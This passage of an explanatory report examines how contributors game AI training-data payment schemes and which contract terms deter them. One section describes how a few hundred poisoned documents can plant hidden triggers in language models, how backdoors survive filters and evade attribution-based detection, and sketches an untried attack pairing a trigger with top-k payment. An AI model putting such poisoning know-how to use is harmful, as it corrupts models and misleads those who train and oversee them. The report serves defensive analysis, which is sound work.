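The cluster rule can do more harm than good if it combines unrelated contributors. Suppose a cheat uses three names and the company mistakenly puts them in a cluster with one honest musician. If the company divides the cluster's money equally among the four names, the cheat gets three-quarters.

In their tests, Burnat and Davidson started with perfect knowledge of ownership and added random errors. A cheating contributor who submitted slightly altered copies under false names had a gain of 1.71 under the ordinary Shapley value.

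| Chance of wrongly linking two contributors | Manipulation gain under the cluster rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.89 |
| 40% | 2.46 |

The defence becomes worse than no defence when the rate of wrong links is somewhere between 10% and 20%. Missed links were much less harmful. When the company missed 40% of the correct links but made no wrong ones, the gain was only 1.13. A cautious company should therefore miss some copies rather than link unrelated contributors.

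The company can also reduce the damage by dividing each cluster's money according to how many distinct examples each name owns. In a separate set of runs with a 20% rate of wrong links, this lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But the company then has to decide who owns the original when several names submit the same work. If it credits whoever uploads first, a thief who uploads a song before its real owner does would get the money.

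### Finding near-duplicates

To find altered copies, a company can use a model that turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The company then scores how similar two vectors are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction, and treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as copies.

The right threshold depends on the data. On news articles, Burnat and Davidson's cluster rule stopped the attack at thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90. At 0.95 and above, the company missed the altered copies because they typically matched the originals at only about 0.92, and the gain was 1.78, about as high as without the defence. On photos, a threshold of 0.99 worked because the altered copies matched the originals almost perfectly.

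Setting the threshold too low causes a different problem. If song A resembles song B, and song B resembles song C, all three go into one cluster even if A and C sound nothing alike. With enough songs, such chains can put most of the catalogue into one cluster. The team therefore estimates a lower limit, where chains become rare, and an upper limit, above which it would miss too many altered copies. For film reviews, the range was 0.78 to 0.92.

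The team calculated the range for one more set of photos before testing it, and the prediction was correct. The gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75, just below the range, and 1.00 from 0.80 upwards. But the gain was also 1.00 with no defence. Each contributor in the photo tests held a different kind of picture, so copying paid little. The prediction is useful for showing where clustering stops causing harm, but it isn't evidence that clustering stopped an attack.

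The altered copies may also have been easier to catch than real ones would be, because the team made them by adding a little random noise to the lists of numbers. A contributor could instead ask a language model to rewrite a whole article, which might bring its similarity to the original well below the threshold. If the company lowered the threshold to catch such rewrites, it would also link more independent reports of the same event.

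These tests were small, with four contributors and 50 items each. One larger run, with eight contributors and 100 articles each, took more than two hours, and the matching run with photos didn't finish in four hours. Clustering reduces the computation when it greatly reduces the number of items. In a catalogue where most works are unique, it saves little, and the comparisons require extra computation.

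### Invented survey answers at Op4G and Slice

Market research companies have long paid strangers for data, and a recent case shows how a supplier can fake contributors on a large scale. In April 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people over two such companies, Op4G and Slice, according to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire. Clients paid the companies to survey their panels, lists of people who have agreed to answer questions.

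Prosecutors say that in 2014 three senior leaders at Op4G decided to increase revenue by making up survey data. They and their partners recruited people they called "ants", who posed as genuine respondents and completed surveys for a small fee. Some of the defendants also worked as ants and took many surveys. Around 2018 the group decided to move the operation to a new company, which became Slice. It also worked with partners at companies abroad.

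The organisers told the ants how to get past the usual checks. Surveys often begin with screening questions that decide who qualifies, such as whether the person is a nurse, and the ants were told how to answer them. The organisers also told them how long to spend on each survey, since finishing a long questionnaire in a minute looks suspicious. Like Michael Smith, the ants used virtual private networks.

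By early 2025 the companies had billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained fraudulent data. In the later years, about 90% of their revenue came from false data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026). Three defendants pleaded guilty in February and March 2026. A fourth, Frank Nappo, pleaded guilty in August, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026).

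In their announcements, prosecutors explain how the ants avoided detection but not how the scheme was discovered, or whether any identity check ever caught an ant. Checking identity documents might not have helped much, because many of the ants were presumably real people who could have proved who they were but lied in their answers. Checking whether one person was behind many accounts would have had a better chance of catching the defendants who took surveys in bulk. But the panel companies were in the best position to do that, and their own leaders were organising the fraud.

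Looking for similar data would have been unreliable too. Ants who followed the same script gave the same answers to the screening questions, but so did every honest person who qualified. Ants could make up different answers to the remaining questions. A client could have learned more by contacting some respondents independently and asking for evidence that they were, for example, nurses.

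## When does gaming the payments also poison the model?

The clients of Op4G and Slice lost money and received false data. An AI company can be harmed in both ways, but many tricks for raising a contributor's pay don't affect the model. Fake prompts and false names, for example, don't have to change the training data. Copies and AI-made filler can make a model worse, even though the people who submit them only want to be paid. A saboteur who joins a payment scheme as an ordinary contributor could do more harm. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

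### Cheating for money and sabotage

Whether bad data counts as data poisoning depends partly on the contributor's intent, but the company usually sees only the effect. The table lists the aim of each trick separately from its effect on the model.

| What the contributor does | Aim | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes plays, prompts or crawls | Money | None, unless the company also trains on records of use |
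| Splits a catalogue among false names | Money | None |
| Alters works to raise their scores | Money | Probably small if few works change |
| Submits copies | Money | Gives the copied works too much weight |
| Submits AI-made filler | Money | Makes the training data less varied, and sometimes less accurate |
| Plants a hidden trigger | Sabotage | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |

Fake use can still affect the model indirectly. If a company trains on its users' conversations, a contributor's 3,000 fake prompts become training data. If it licenses more of whatever data seems popular, fake demand changes which data it buys.

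The Outlier Attack by Wang and colleagues only slightly changes correctly labelled pictures, so there is no obvious reason for it to damage the model much. The attack on federated learning by Gao and colleagues had mixed effects on accuracy.

Duplicate works affect the model more than altered works do, because they change how often the same material appears in training. Suppose a training set has 100 different songs, and one songwriter submits their song ten times instead of once. That song now makes up 10 of 109 items, or 9% of the training set instead of 1%, and the model is more likely to imitate or memorise it.

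AI companies can also damage their own models by cheating, as the unlearning experiment by Keating and colleagues showed.

### How few documents can plant a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest experiment of this kind up to then. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared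 in its input.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked on every size of model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no clear difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as models without the backdoor.

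Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the study didn't test whether it would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how poisoned models behave after post-training. The team trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The planted behaviour was a harmful action instead of gibberish. When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. Without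 a trigger, it almost never did. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores stayed within one point of a clean model's.

That 0.1% comes to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the agent took the harmful action on 1.4% of prompts. Ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study therefore had only a small effect, so 250 isn't a general threshold for planting any behaviour in any model. But a determined contributor may still be able to supply 500,000 documents, since Michael Smith cheaply obtained hundreds of thousands of songs.

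It isn't clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. The two studies differed in the behaviours they tested and in how they trained their models, so neither result shows what would happen in a much larger commercial model.

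Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the training data and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. Their results roughly fit:

relative increase in perplexity = C × (corrupted share)ᵃ

C and a changed with the model's size and how long it had trained. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.1% cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, because a well-trained model is near the point where its error is lowest, so small changes to the model add little error. The exponents measured in real models weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest this is because some rare examples matter far more than typical ones.

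A few hundred careless documents should therefore barely affect the general quality of a model trained on billions of tokens. But the same number written to teach the model one trigger might succeed, because they all push it towards the same behaviour.

### Does payment by influence discourage bad data?

Paying by influence can make careless data less profitable. In one simulation, Burnat and Davidson had one of eight contributors mislabel some of its examples. Under the Shapley value, this contributor earned 57% of what it would have earned with honest data, compared with 98% under equal pay per name or per example.

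To see what this means in money, suppose each contributor would have earned $1,000 if all were honest. Under equal pay, the careless contributor still gets $980. The missing $20 is presumably its share of the drop in the model's value, which all eight bear equally, so the wrong labels cost the group about $160. Under the Shapley value, the careless contributor gets $570. The payments must still add up to what the model is worth:

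$8,000 − $160 − $570 = $7,270 for the other seven

That is $270 more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest, because their correct labels matter more when someone else's are wrong.

Under Shapley payment, a contributor who labels carelessly profits only if it saves more than $430 worth of work, compared with just over $20 under equal pay. The larger penalty should discourage some lazy contributors, but a saboteur can treat the $430 as the price of the attack, and the company still pays them the other $570.

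The deterrent also works only when the damage affects what the company measures. Burnat and Davidson based payments on accuracy, which wrong labels reduce but a hidden trigger might not. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on the benchmarks after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A company that paid according to those scores would have had no reason to pay the poisoner less.

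Some cheats, such as the attacker in the federated learning experiment, earn more without clearly harming the model's accuracy. Payments based on influence therefore penalise obvious mistakes but can reward bad data that looks helpful.

A rule that pays separately for each output could also reward a hidden trigger. A top-k rule, for example, pays whether or not the output is good. Someone who planted 250 documents containing the trigger and then used it in their own prompts might fill all k paid places. The attack would work only if the attribution method gave the planted documents high scores, and it doesn't appear to have been tried.

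### Why a fair payment doesn't fix the model

Payment and training are separate steps, so a company can pay a contributor less for wrong labels and still train on all of them. In the simulation, removing only contributors whose data scored below zero wouldn't have helped, because the mislabelled data still earned a positive amount.

Copies cause the same problem. The cluster rule pays for ten copies of a song as if they were one, but if the company then trains on everything it received, the song still appears ten times in the training data. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this. They tested only the payments, not a trained model, and their guarantees don't cover poisoning.

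The company can close this gap by training on the same cleaned data it used to calculate the payments. It can keep one copy of each song, or keep all ten copies and give each a tenth of the usual weight. This handles duplicates, but a poisoned document that resembles nothing else would stay in the training data at full weight.

### AI-made filler from paid workers

People who produce training data for money already submit filler. Scale AI, which hires contractors to write and check training data, ran a programme for Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ experts. Futurism reported that, according to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT. In many cases, the spammers still got paid.

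OpenAI has had a similar problem. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors helping to improve the company's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

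Researchers who pay people online to write short texts also receive AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected such texts, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. That figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI, because some researchers never checked and others may have missed it. The paper cites two direct estimates. One is that 30% to 40% of workers use AI, and the other comes from a study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

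The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues, such as an AI-like style or suspiciously fast answers. Twenty-five removed the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work.

These workers were paid for the work they handed in, not for its use or influence, and that rewards speed. A licensing scheme that divides money equally among all registered works, as STIM does with its training revenue, also rewards quantity. Ordinary filler should earn little under a rule that pays only for high scores, unless the filler resembles what users ask for.

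AI-written text isn't always worse than human text, and some of the researchers said it could improve grammar and fluency. AI companies also train on generated text deliberately, but in that case they know which text a model wrote and can check it first. A company that pays for human judgement and unknowingly gets a chatbot's answers may teach its model to repeat the chatbot's mistakes. This is especially a problem when the job is to judge the chatbot's own answers.

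Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier research warning that training on generated text can contribute to model collapse, in which models gradually lose the variety of human writing. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one human text in 100 uses a rare dialect, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 100 new texts:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% chance that none of them uses the dialect

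If the next model trains only on those 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that they contain no example of the dialect, in which case no later model in the chain can recover it. Larger samples make this less likely, but the rarest styles remain at risk. If the company keeps the human texts in the training set, the dialect stays available but becomes rarer as the amount of filler grows. The harm therefore depends on how much human writing the filler replaces, and no operator of a payment scheme has published that figure.

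### Can attribution scores find poison?

When a model does something harmful, the company can look for the cause by first checking the training examples with the highest attribution scores. This approach predates most payment schemes, but *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that gradient-based scores are often unreliable for complex models.

Ordinary influence functions can make a poisoned example look less important than it is. They estimate what would happen if the example left the training set, but they calculate the curvature as if it were still there. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this. In logistic regression, the correction is:

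rescaled influence = ordinary influence ÷ (1 − h)

In a model with one parameter, h is the share of the total curvature that comes from the example. The correction raises an ordinary example's score by 1% if it supplies 1% of the curvature, but makes an unusual example's score five times as large if it supplies 80%. Examples with such a large share are more common when a model has many parameters and little data, since fewer other examples constrain each parameter.

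Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on a model that distinguishes pictures of trucks from pictures of cars. They added a wrongly labelled picture to the training data and compared the predicted effect of removing it with the real effect. The ordinary scores tended to underestimate the effect, while the rescaled ones came close. Rescaling is useful against an attacker who chooses examples that ordinary scores would overlook. But the model was a simple logistic regression that used ready-made descriptions of the pictures, and the researchers already knew which picture was wrong.

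The correction could also make payments easier to manipulate. It raises the scores of unusual examples most, and the Outlier Attack works by making ordinary examples look unusual. A company might therefore want to use rescaled scores to investigate its data but not to pay for it.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, 250 of which contained a backdoor. Existing gradient-based methods were consistently poor at finding the 250, because poisoned and clean examples looked very similar. A new method, which tracks how each example affects the model's internal representation of a text, found them with nearly 100% precision.

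That search began with a prompt that had already set off the backdoor. A company that doesn't know the trigger has no bad output to investigate, so even an excellent attribution method may help only after somebody has used the backdoor.

A company that tests each contributor's data separately before accepting it can still miss poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a small set of poisoned examples alone, and it sometimes didn't learn the backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones for the same task, the model learned the backdoor reliably.

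The clean examples helped because they showed the model what the trigger changes. If every example a model sees contains the trigger and the bad behavior, the model may learn to behave that way all the time. Once it also sees normal examples without the trigger, it can learn to link the bad behavior to the trigger. In a payment scheme, honest contributors would unknowingly supply those normal examples, so a submission that looked harmless in testing could become dangerous in the full training set.

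### What filters and records of origin add

AI companies filter web pages before training on them, mainly to remove spam, broken text and pages in the wrong language. Graf and colleagues tested whether these filters also remove poison. They took saved web pages with comment sections, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through standard filters. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed with planted comments and 7.2% with the original ones. The filters removed most pages either way, and the difference between the two pass rates was not significant.

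Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Fluently written false claims survive because the rewriting is supposed to keep the text's meaning.

A filter built to detect poison would have to catch nearly all of it. If a saboteur submits 5,000 poisoned documents and the filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues add that poison written as ordinary prose has few features a filter could recognise.

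Provenance records, which show where a work came from and who supplied it, let a company that finds one poisoned work trace everything else from the same account, remove it and retrain. Suppliers are easier to trace in a payment scheme than in anonymous web comments, because the company needs to know where to send the money. Provenance records can also help against filler, since a text reliably dated to before modern chatbots existed was almost certainly written by a person.

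But a record of where data came from can be accurate even when the data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Such an attacker might have a real name, a valid contract and a bank account. Since no company can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend also checking what an agent is about to do, for example by asking a person to approve risky commands.

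## Which payment terms would make manipulation unprofitable?

An AI company can make cheating unprofitable without catching every cheat. Contract terms can delay payment, cancel it, or make it expensive to register under a second name, so that a cheat expects to lose more than it gains. Most of these terms work only as well as the company's fraud detection, and nearly all of them burden honest contributors to some extent.

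### What each basis of payment rewards

| Payment | What earns more | Who can game it | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per catalogue | A catalogue that looks valuable at signing | Contributors who pad the catalogue; an AI company that understates its plans | No extra pay if the work proves valuable |
| Equal share per work | More registered works | Contributors who submit filler or copies | A smaller share for each real work |
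| Fee per event | More crawls, citations or outputs | Contributors who fake events; an AI company that leaves some out | Little from fake events, unless the payer cuts its prices |
| Pro-rata pool | A larger share of all use | Contributors with fake accounts | Every fake use takes money from them |
| User-centric payment | Users who choose few other works | Contributors with stolen or free accounts | Less pay per use from heavy users |
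| Influence payment | Higher attribution scores | Contributors who alter, copy or split works; an AI company that adjusts its model | Pay that depends on unreliable scores |

A low price per use can by itself discourage fake use. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports prices starting at $0.001 a page, alongside direct deals worth up to $50 million a year. At that lowest price, a publisher using a $20 monthly AI subscription to trigger paid fetches would need more than 20,000 a month to make a profit.

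Licensing deals may also be moving towards uses that a machine can count. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licences, says training is becoming a smaller part of them. If that continues, fake questions and crawls will become a bigger problem than altered training data.

### Identity checks, deposits and caps

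A ban does little if the cheat can return under another name, which identity checks make harder. These checks can also expose someone who splits a catalogue among several names without copying anything. So can looking for linked accounts and similar behaviour, as Burnat and Davidson suggest. But a cheat can pay other people to lend their names, so identity checks raise the cost of extra names without ruling them out.

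An entry fee does the same. In the earlier example of ten contributors sharing $10,000, a second name brought in $818. A fee above $818 would make the second name unprofitable, but an honest contributor would pay the fee too and keep less than $182 of their $1,000.

A refundable deposit costs honest people less. Suppose the company has a one-in-four chance of discovering that two names belong to one person, and then cancels the second name's pay and keeps its deposit. The cheat breaks even when:

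75% × $818 = 25% × deposit

deposit = $2,454

An honest contributor gets the deposit back, but borrowing $2,454 at 10% interest costs $245 a year, and some people couldn't borrow it at all.

Caps and minimums have the same strengths and weaknesses as in music streaming. Under a top-k rule, a company could also cap the number of paid places for each verified owner. One song submitted three times would no longer take three places, but a composer who wrote three of the most influential songs would earn less.

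### How a holdback works

A holdback keeps back earned pay for a set period so that the company can cancel it after finding fraud. Suppose a cheat earns the same amount every month and the company catches the cheat with probability p in any month. The company then closes the account and cancels all pay it still holds. If it holds pay for h months, the cheat collects the first month's pay only by escaping detection in that month and the next h months. The chance of this is (1 − p)ʰ⁺¹. Each later month's pay requires one more month without detection:

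expected months of pay = (1 − p)ʰ⁺¹ + (1 − p)ʰ⁺² + (1 − p)ʰ⁺³ + … = (1 − p)ʰ⁺¹ ÷ p

If p is 0.2, a cheat expects 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 months of pay without a holdback and 0.8⁷ ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.05 months with a six-month holdback.

| Chance of catching the cheat each month | No holdback | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0 | 16.3 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

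A holdback does little to deter cheating where detection is poor. If the chance of being caught is 5% a month, even a year's delay in payment leaves the cheat with more than ten months of pay on average.

The cheat also has to keep paying for fake accounts. Fraud loses money once the chance of collecting a month's pay falls below the fraud's cost divided by its revenue. By Michael Smith's 2017 estimate, a $10 account earned about $95 a month, so that chance would have to fall below 10.5%. With p at 0.2, this takes a ten-month holdback. A cap allows a much shorter one. In the earlier example of a music service with a 1,000-play cap, a €10 account earned €23, so a three-month holdback would be enough.

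If the cheat can open a new account as soon as the old one closes, there is no limit to the total they can earn. With a six-month holdback, each month's pay has a 21% chance of being paid out, so a year of fraud brings in about 2.5 months of pay and five years bring in about 12.6. Without the holdback, a year brings in 9.6 months of pay and five years bring in 48. Returning becomes unprofitable only if each new account costs more than the cheat expects to earn from it, which is 1.05 months of pay with the holdback and 4 months without it.

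The calculation assumes that the company is as likely to find old fraud as current fraud. If the company checks only current activity, a cheat who runs bots for one month and then stops has an 80% chance of collecting that month's pay, with or without a holdback. The company therefore has to keep checking each month's records for as long as it holds that month's money.

Under a six-month holdback, the company always owes $600 to an honest contributor who earns $100 a month. Borrowing that amount at 10% costs the contributor $60 a year, or 5% of their income. They also receive only six months of pay in their first year, and they could lose the $600 if the company goes bankrupt, unless an independent party holds it in trust.

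False alarms also become more expensive, since each one now cancels seven months of pay ($700) instead of one ($100). The company could limit this harm by holding disputed money until an appeal ends. It could also shorten the holdback after a contributor's first year, since only 7% of cheats would last that long at a 20% detection rate, although a patient cheat could submit honest work for a year to qualify.

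### Repayment and random audits

A repayment clause covers money the company has already paid out, but it is worth only what the company can collect. If the company recovers everything from half the cheats it catches, their average take without a holdback falls from 4 months of pay to 2. The company can recover money most easily from contributors who also have honest royalties, because it can deduct the debt from those.

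Random audits can find fraud that automatic checks miss. An auditor can ask a musician for unfinished recordings, or contact the people behind a set of survey answers. Suppose the company audits 5% of contributors and every audit finds any fraud there is. A cheat who would gain $1,000 breaks even when:

95% × $1,000 = 5% × penalty

penalty = $19,000

Few individuals could pay that much, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual damage. If the company audits half of the contributors whose pay rises suspiciously, a penalty of just over $1,000 is enough for that group. These audits burden honest contributors who suddenly become popular, so the company should pay for them.

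### Secret or changing scoring methods

Keeping the scoring method secret offers weak protection. The Outlier Attack worked against three scoring methods in the same test by Wang and colleagues, so switching among them would not have stopped it.

Choosing the scoring method at random makes manipulation unprofitable only if a change that raises a work's score under one method lowers it enough under another. If a change multiplies pay by 1.4 under one method and by 0.5 under the other, and each method is equally likely to be used, it multiplies pay by 0.95 on average and loses money. If the first figure were 3, the average would be 1.75 and the change would still be profitable.

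Secrecy also lets an AI company calculate the scores in several ways and use whichever pays contributors least. To prevent this, the contract could list the permitted methods, and the company could tell an independent party which one it will use before contributors submit their works. Everyone would learn the choice after the scoring.

### Audit rights over the AI company

Contributors also need protection from underpayment. To check usage payments, an auditor needs the company's logs and revenue records. Rights holders can also test the company's report themselves. A collecting society could ask 50 ordinary-looking questions that each lead to a citation of a member's page, then check whether all 50 citations appear in the report. If the company leaves out a random 10% of citations, the chance that all 50 appear is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

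Influence payments are harder to audit, because a company can adjust its model to lower the payments and still report correct scores for the adjusted model. An auditor therefore needs earlier versions of the model and a record of its later training. The contract could also base pay on the average score across several versions. In the experiment by Keating and colleagues, averaging the scores from the original model and the version after weak unlearning would have given authors about 60 cents of each dollar under TRAK instead of 47.

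Most contributors could not afford such audits alone. Royalty contracts often make the payer cover the cost of an audit that finds an underpayment above a set percentage, and an AI licence could do the same.

### Can a payment rule make honesty the best strategy?

Researchers have designed data markets in which people earn the most by being honest, but each design covers only some kinds of dishonesty.

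*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market where a buyer brings a prediction task and bids an amount for each unit of extra accuracy. The market sets its price before receiving the bid. If the bid is below the price, the market adds noise to the data, which makes the buyer's predictions less accurate. The buyer pays the bid times the accuracy gain, minus the integral of the accuracy gain over all lower bids.

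Suppose the price is $10 and each extra dollar of the bid, up to that price, buys one more percentage point of accuracy. A point is worth $6 to the buyer:

| Bid | Points gained | Worth to the buyer | Payment | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 4 | $24 | 4 × 4 − 8 = $8 | $16 |
| $6 | 6 | $36 | 6 × 6 − 18 = $18 | $18 |
| $8 | 8 | $48 | 8 × 8 − 32 = $32 | $16 |

The buyer does best by bidding the true value. The proof assumes that extra noise never improves a prediction and that buyers don't lie about the task.

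Paying sellers by Shapley value doesn't make them honest. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers can cheat only by copying their data, and they discourage this by cutting a seller's payment more the more closely the data resembles other data on sale. In one version, each other exact copy on sale halves the payment for a dataset. Two sellers with identical data worth $1 would then get 25 cents each instead of 50. If one of them adds a copy, that seller's total falls to 17 cents, but the honest seller loses even more, dropping to 8 cents.

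The market also leaves half the dollar unpaid when both sellers are honest. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out all the money and resist copying. The penalty would be especially harsh in a large music catalogue. A song with a similarity of only 0.1 to each of 100 others would have its payment halved ten times, to about a thousandth of its Shapley value. The proof doesn't cover sellers who alter their works to raise their scores.

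*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies contributors who train a model together without sharing their data. To calculate Shapley values, the server retrains the model on many combinations of data and has to trust contributors to use the pieces it asks for. High accuracy in one of these runs raises a contributor's score if they supplied a larger share of that run's data than of the full dataset, and lowers it if they supplied a smaller share.

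Suppose a contributor owns 4 of the 12 pieces of data. In a test with 3 of its pieces and 1 of another contributor's, it can secretly use all 4 of its own to raise accuracy. In a test with 1 of its pieces and 7 from others, it can poison its own piece to lower accuracy.

In experiments with data on rents, bank customers and health, such attacks multiplied the attacker's Shapley value by 2.1 to 3.1 and lowered the other contributors' values. The attack doesn't change the finished model, but it can make the next model less accurate if the server uses the scores to choose training data. When the server kept only the two highest-scoring pieces of rental data, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.5%.

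Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which uses only tests where each contributor supplies all of its data or none. High accuracy in a test that includes a contributor never lowers that contributor's score, so the contributor does best by using good data every time. The attacks gained nothing under this rule. The proof assumes that contributors believe their real data produces the best model and don't want to damage the model. Zheng and colleagues leave open what happens when a contributor also wants to poison it.

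Truth-Shapley is also vulnerable to the shell company attack described by Lee and colleagues, because it values each contributor's collection as a whole. Their remedy is to value each item separately and add up the values, but Zheng and colleagues manipulated that calculation. An AI company that holds all the data is safe from both attacks if it uses this remedy, because contributors can't change their data between tests. If contributors keep their data, the company needs both Truth-Shapley and identity checks.

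*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) addresses invented data. Its buyers want to know an average, such as the typical delivery time in a city. The contributor with the lowest costs takes all but one of the measurements, and the contributor with the next-lowest costs takes the remaining one. The broker who runs the market compares their averages, deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, and adds a bonus equal to the penalty an honest contributor should expect.

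Suppose the main contributor has to take 25 measurements at $1 each, and the measurements have a variance of 100. The rule sets the penalty at $6.25 times the squared difference. If the contributor takes only 20 measurements and invents the other 5 to match their average, its average becomes less accurate:

extra expected penalty = $6.25 × (100 ÷ 20 − 100 ÷ 25) = $6.25

The contributor saves $5 but loses $6.25, so cheating is unprofitable. However, the comparison with a single measurement is very noisy. The bonus is $650 for $25 of work, and the penalty averages the same amount but varies widely, so an unlucky honest contributor might owe the broker money. Chen and colleagues note that payments vary less if several contributors have equally low costs and share the work evenly.

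Under this rule, honesty is also the best choice only if the other contributor is honest. If both submit the same invented average, the penalty disappears and the main contributor collects at least $675 for no work. One person using two names could do this alone. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can make honest collection the best choice whatever others do, because anyone can invent data for free when nobody else has real data to check it against. They also assume that the broker is trustworthy and knows everyone's costs, and that the measurements follow a normal distribution with a known variance. The method suits surveys and sensor readings better than songs and articles, which have no common average to compare.

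### What current AI licences publish

The published terms of AI licences mostly concern what counts as use and how the money is divided. The Internet Licensing Collective launched in November 2026 with Yahoo as its first customer. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the collective as nonprofit and publisher-led. Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue for content used in Scout, its AI search engine, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The amount is secret. Payouts depend on how much of a publisher's content Scout uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to a Nieman Lab item with the same title (Deck, 2026).

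This is close to a pro-rata pool, so a publisher who asks Scout fake questions would mainly take money from other publishers, and Yahoo would lose little. Google is expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme, which some critics doubt (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). If Google alone measures that value, publishers will need audit rights more than they would with a simple count.

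Some published terms limit manipulation, such as STIM's reporting requirements and ElevenLabs' refusal to pay for speech generated on free accounts. The Authors Guild's model clauses on consent and fair pay for AI uses are for contracts between authors and publishers, not licences with AI companies. Contributors can't tell from any of these terms whether a licence also includes a holdback, a repayment clause or random audits, so they would need to check the full contract before signing.

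### The case for flat or collective payment

A flat fee avoids most of these problems and requires no spending on scoring or fraud detection. It also suited nearly all the creators in the *What's a Credit Worth?* test. Flat fees negotiated one by one mostly go to the largest publishers, as Rijo notes, but a collective can negotiate for small ones too.

The main objection to equal payment is that it ignores differences in contribution. Suppose ten contributors share $1,000 equally, but one of them supplies $400 of the value and could earn $250 elsewhere. She leaves, the pool shrinks to $600, and the other nine get $67 each instead of $100. If the collective had paid her $260, the others would have received $82 each. Evidence that her work was worth much more than average would have been enough to set her payment, without an exact score, and the collective could have obtained it by retraining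 a model once without her catalogue.

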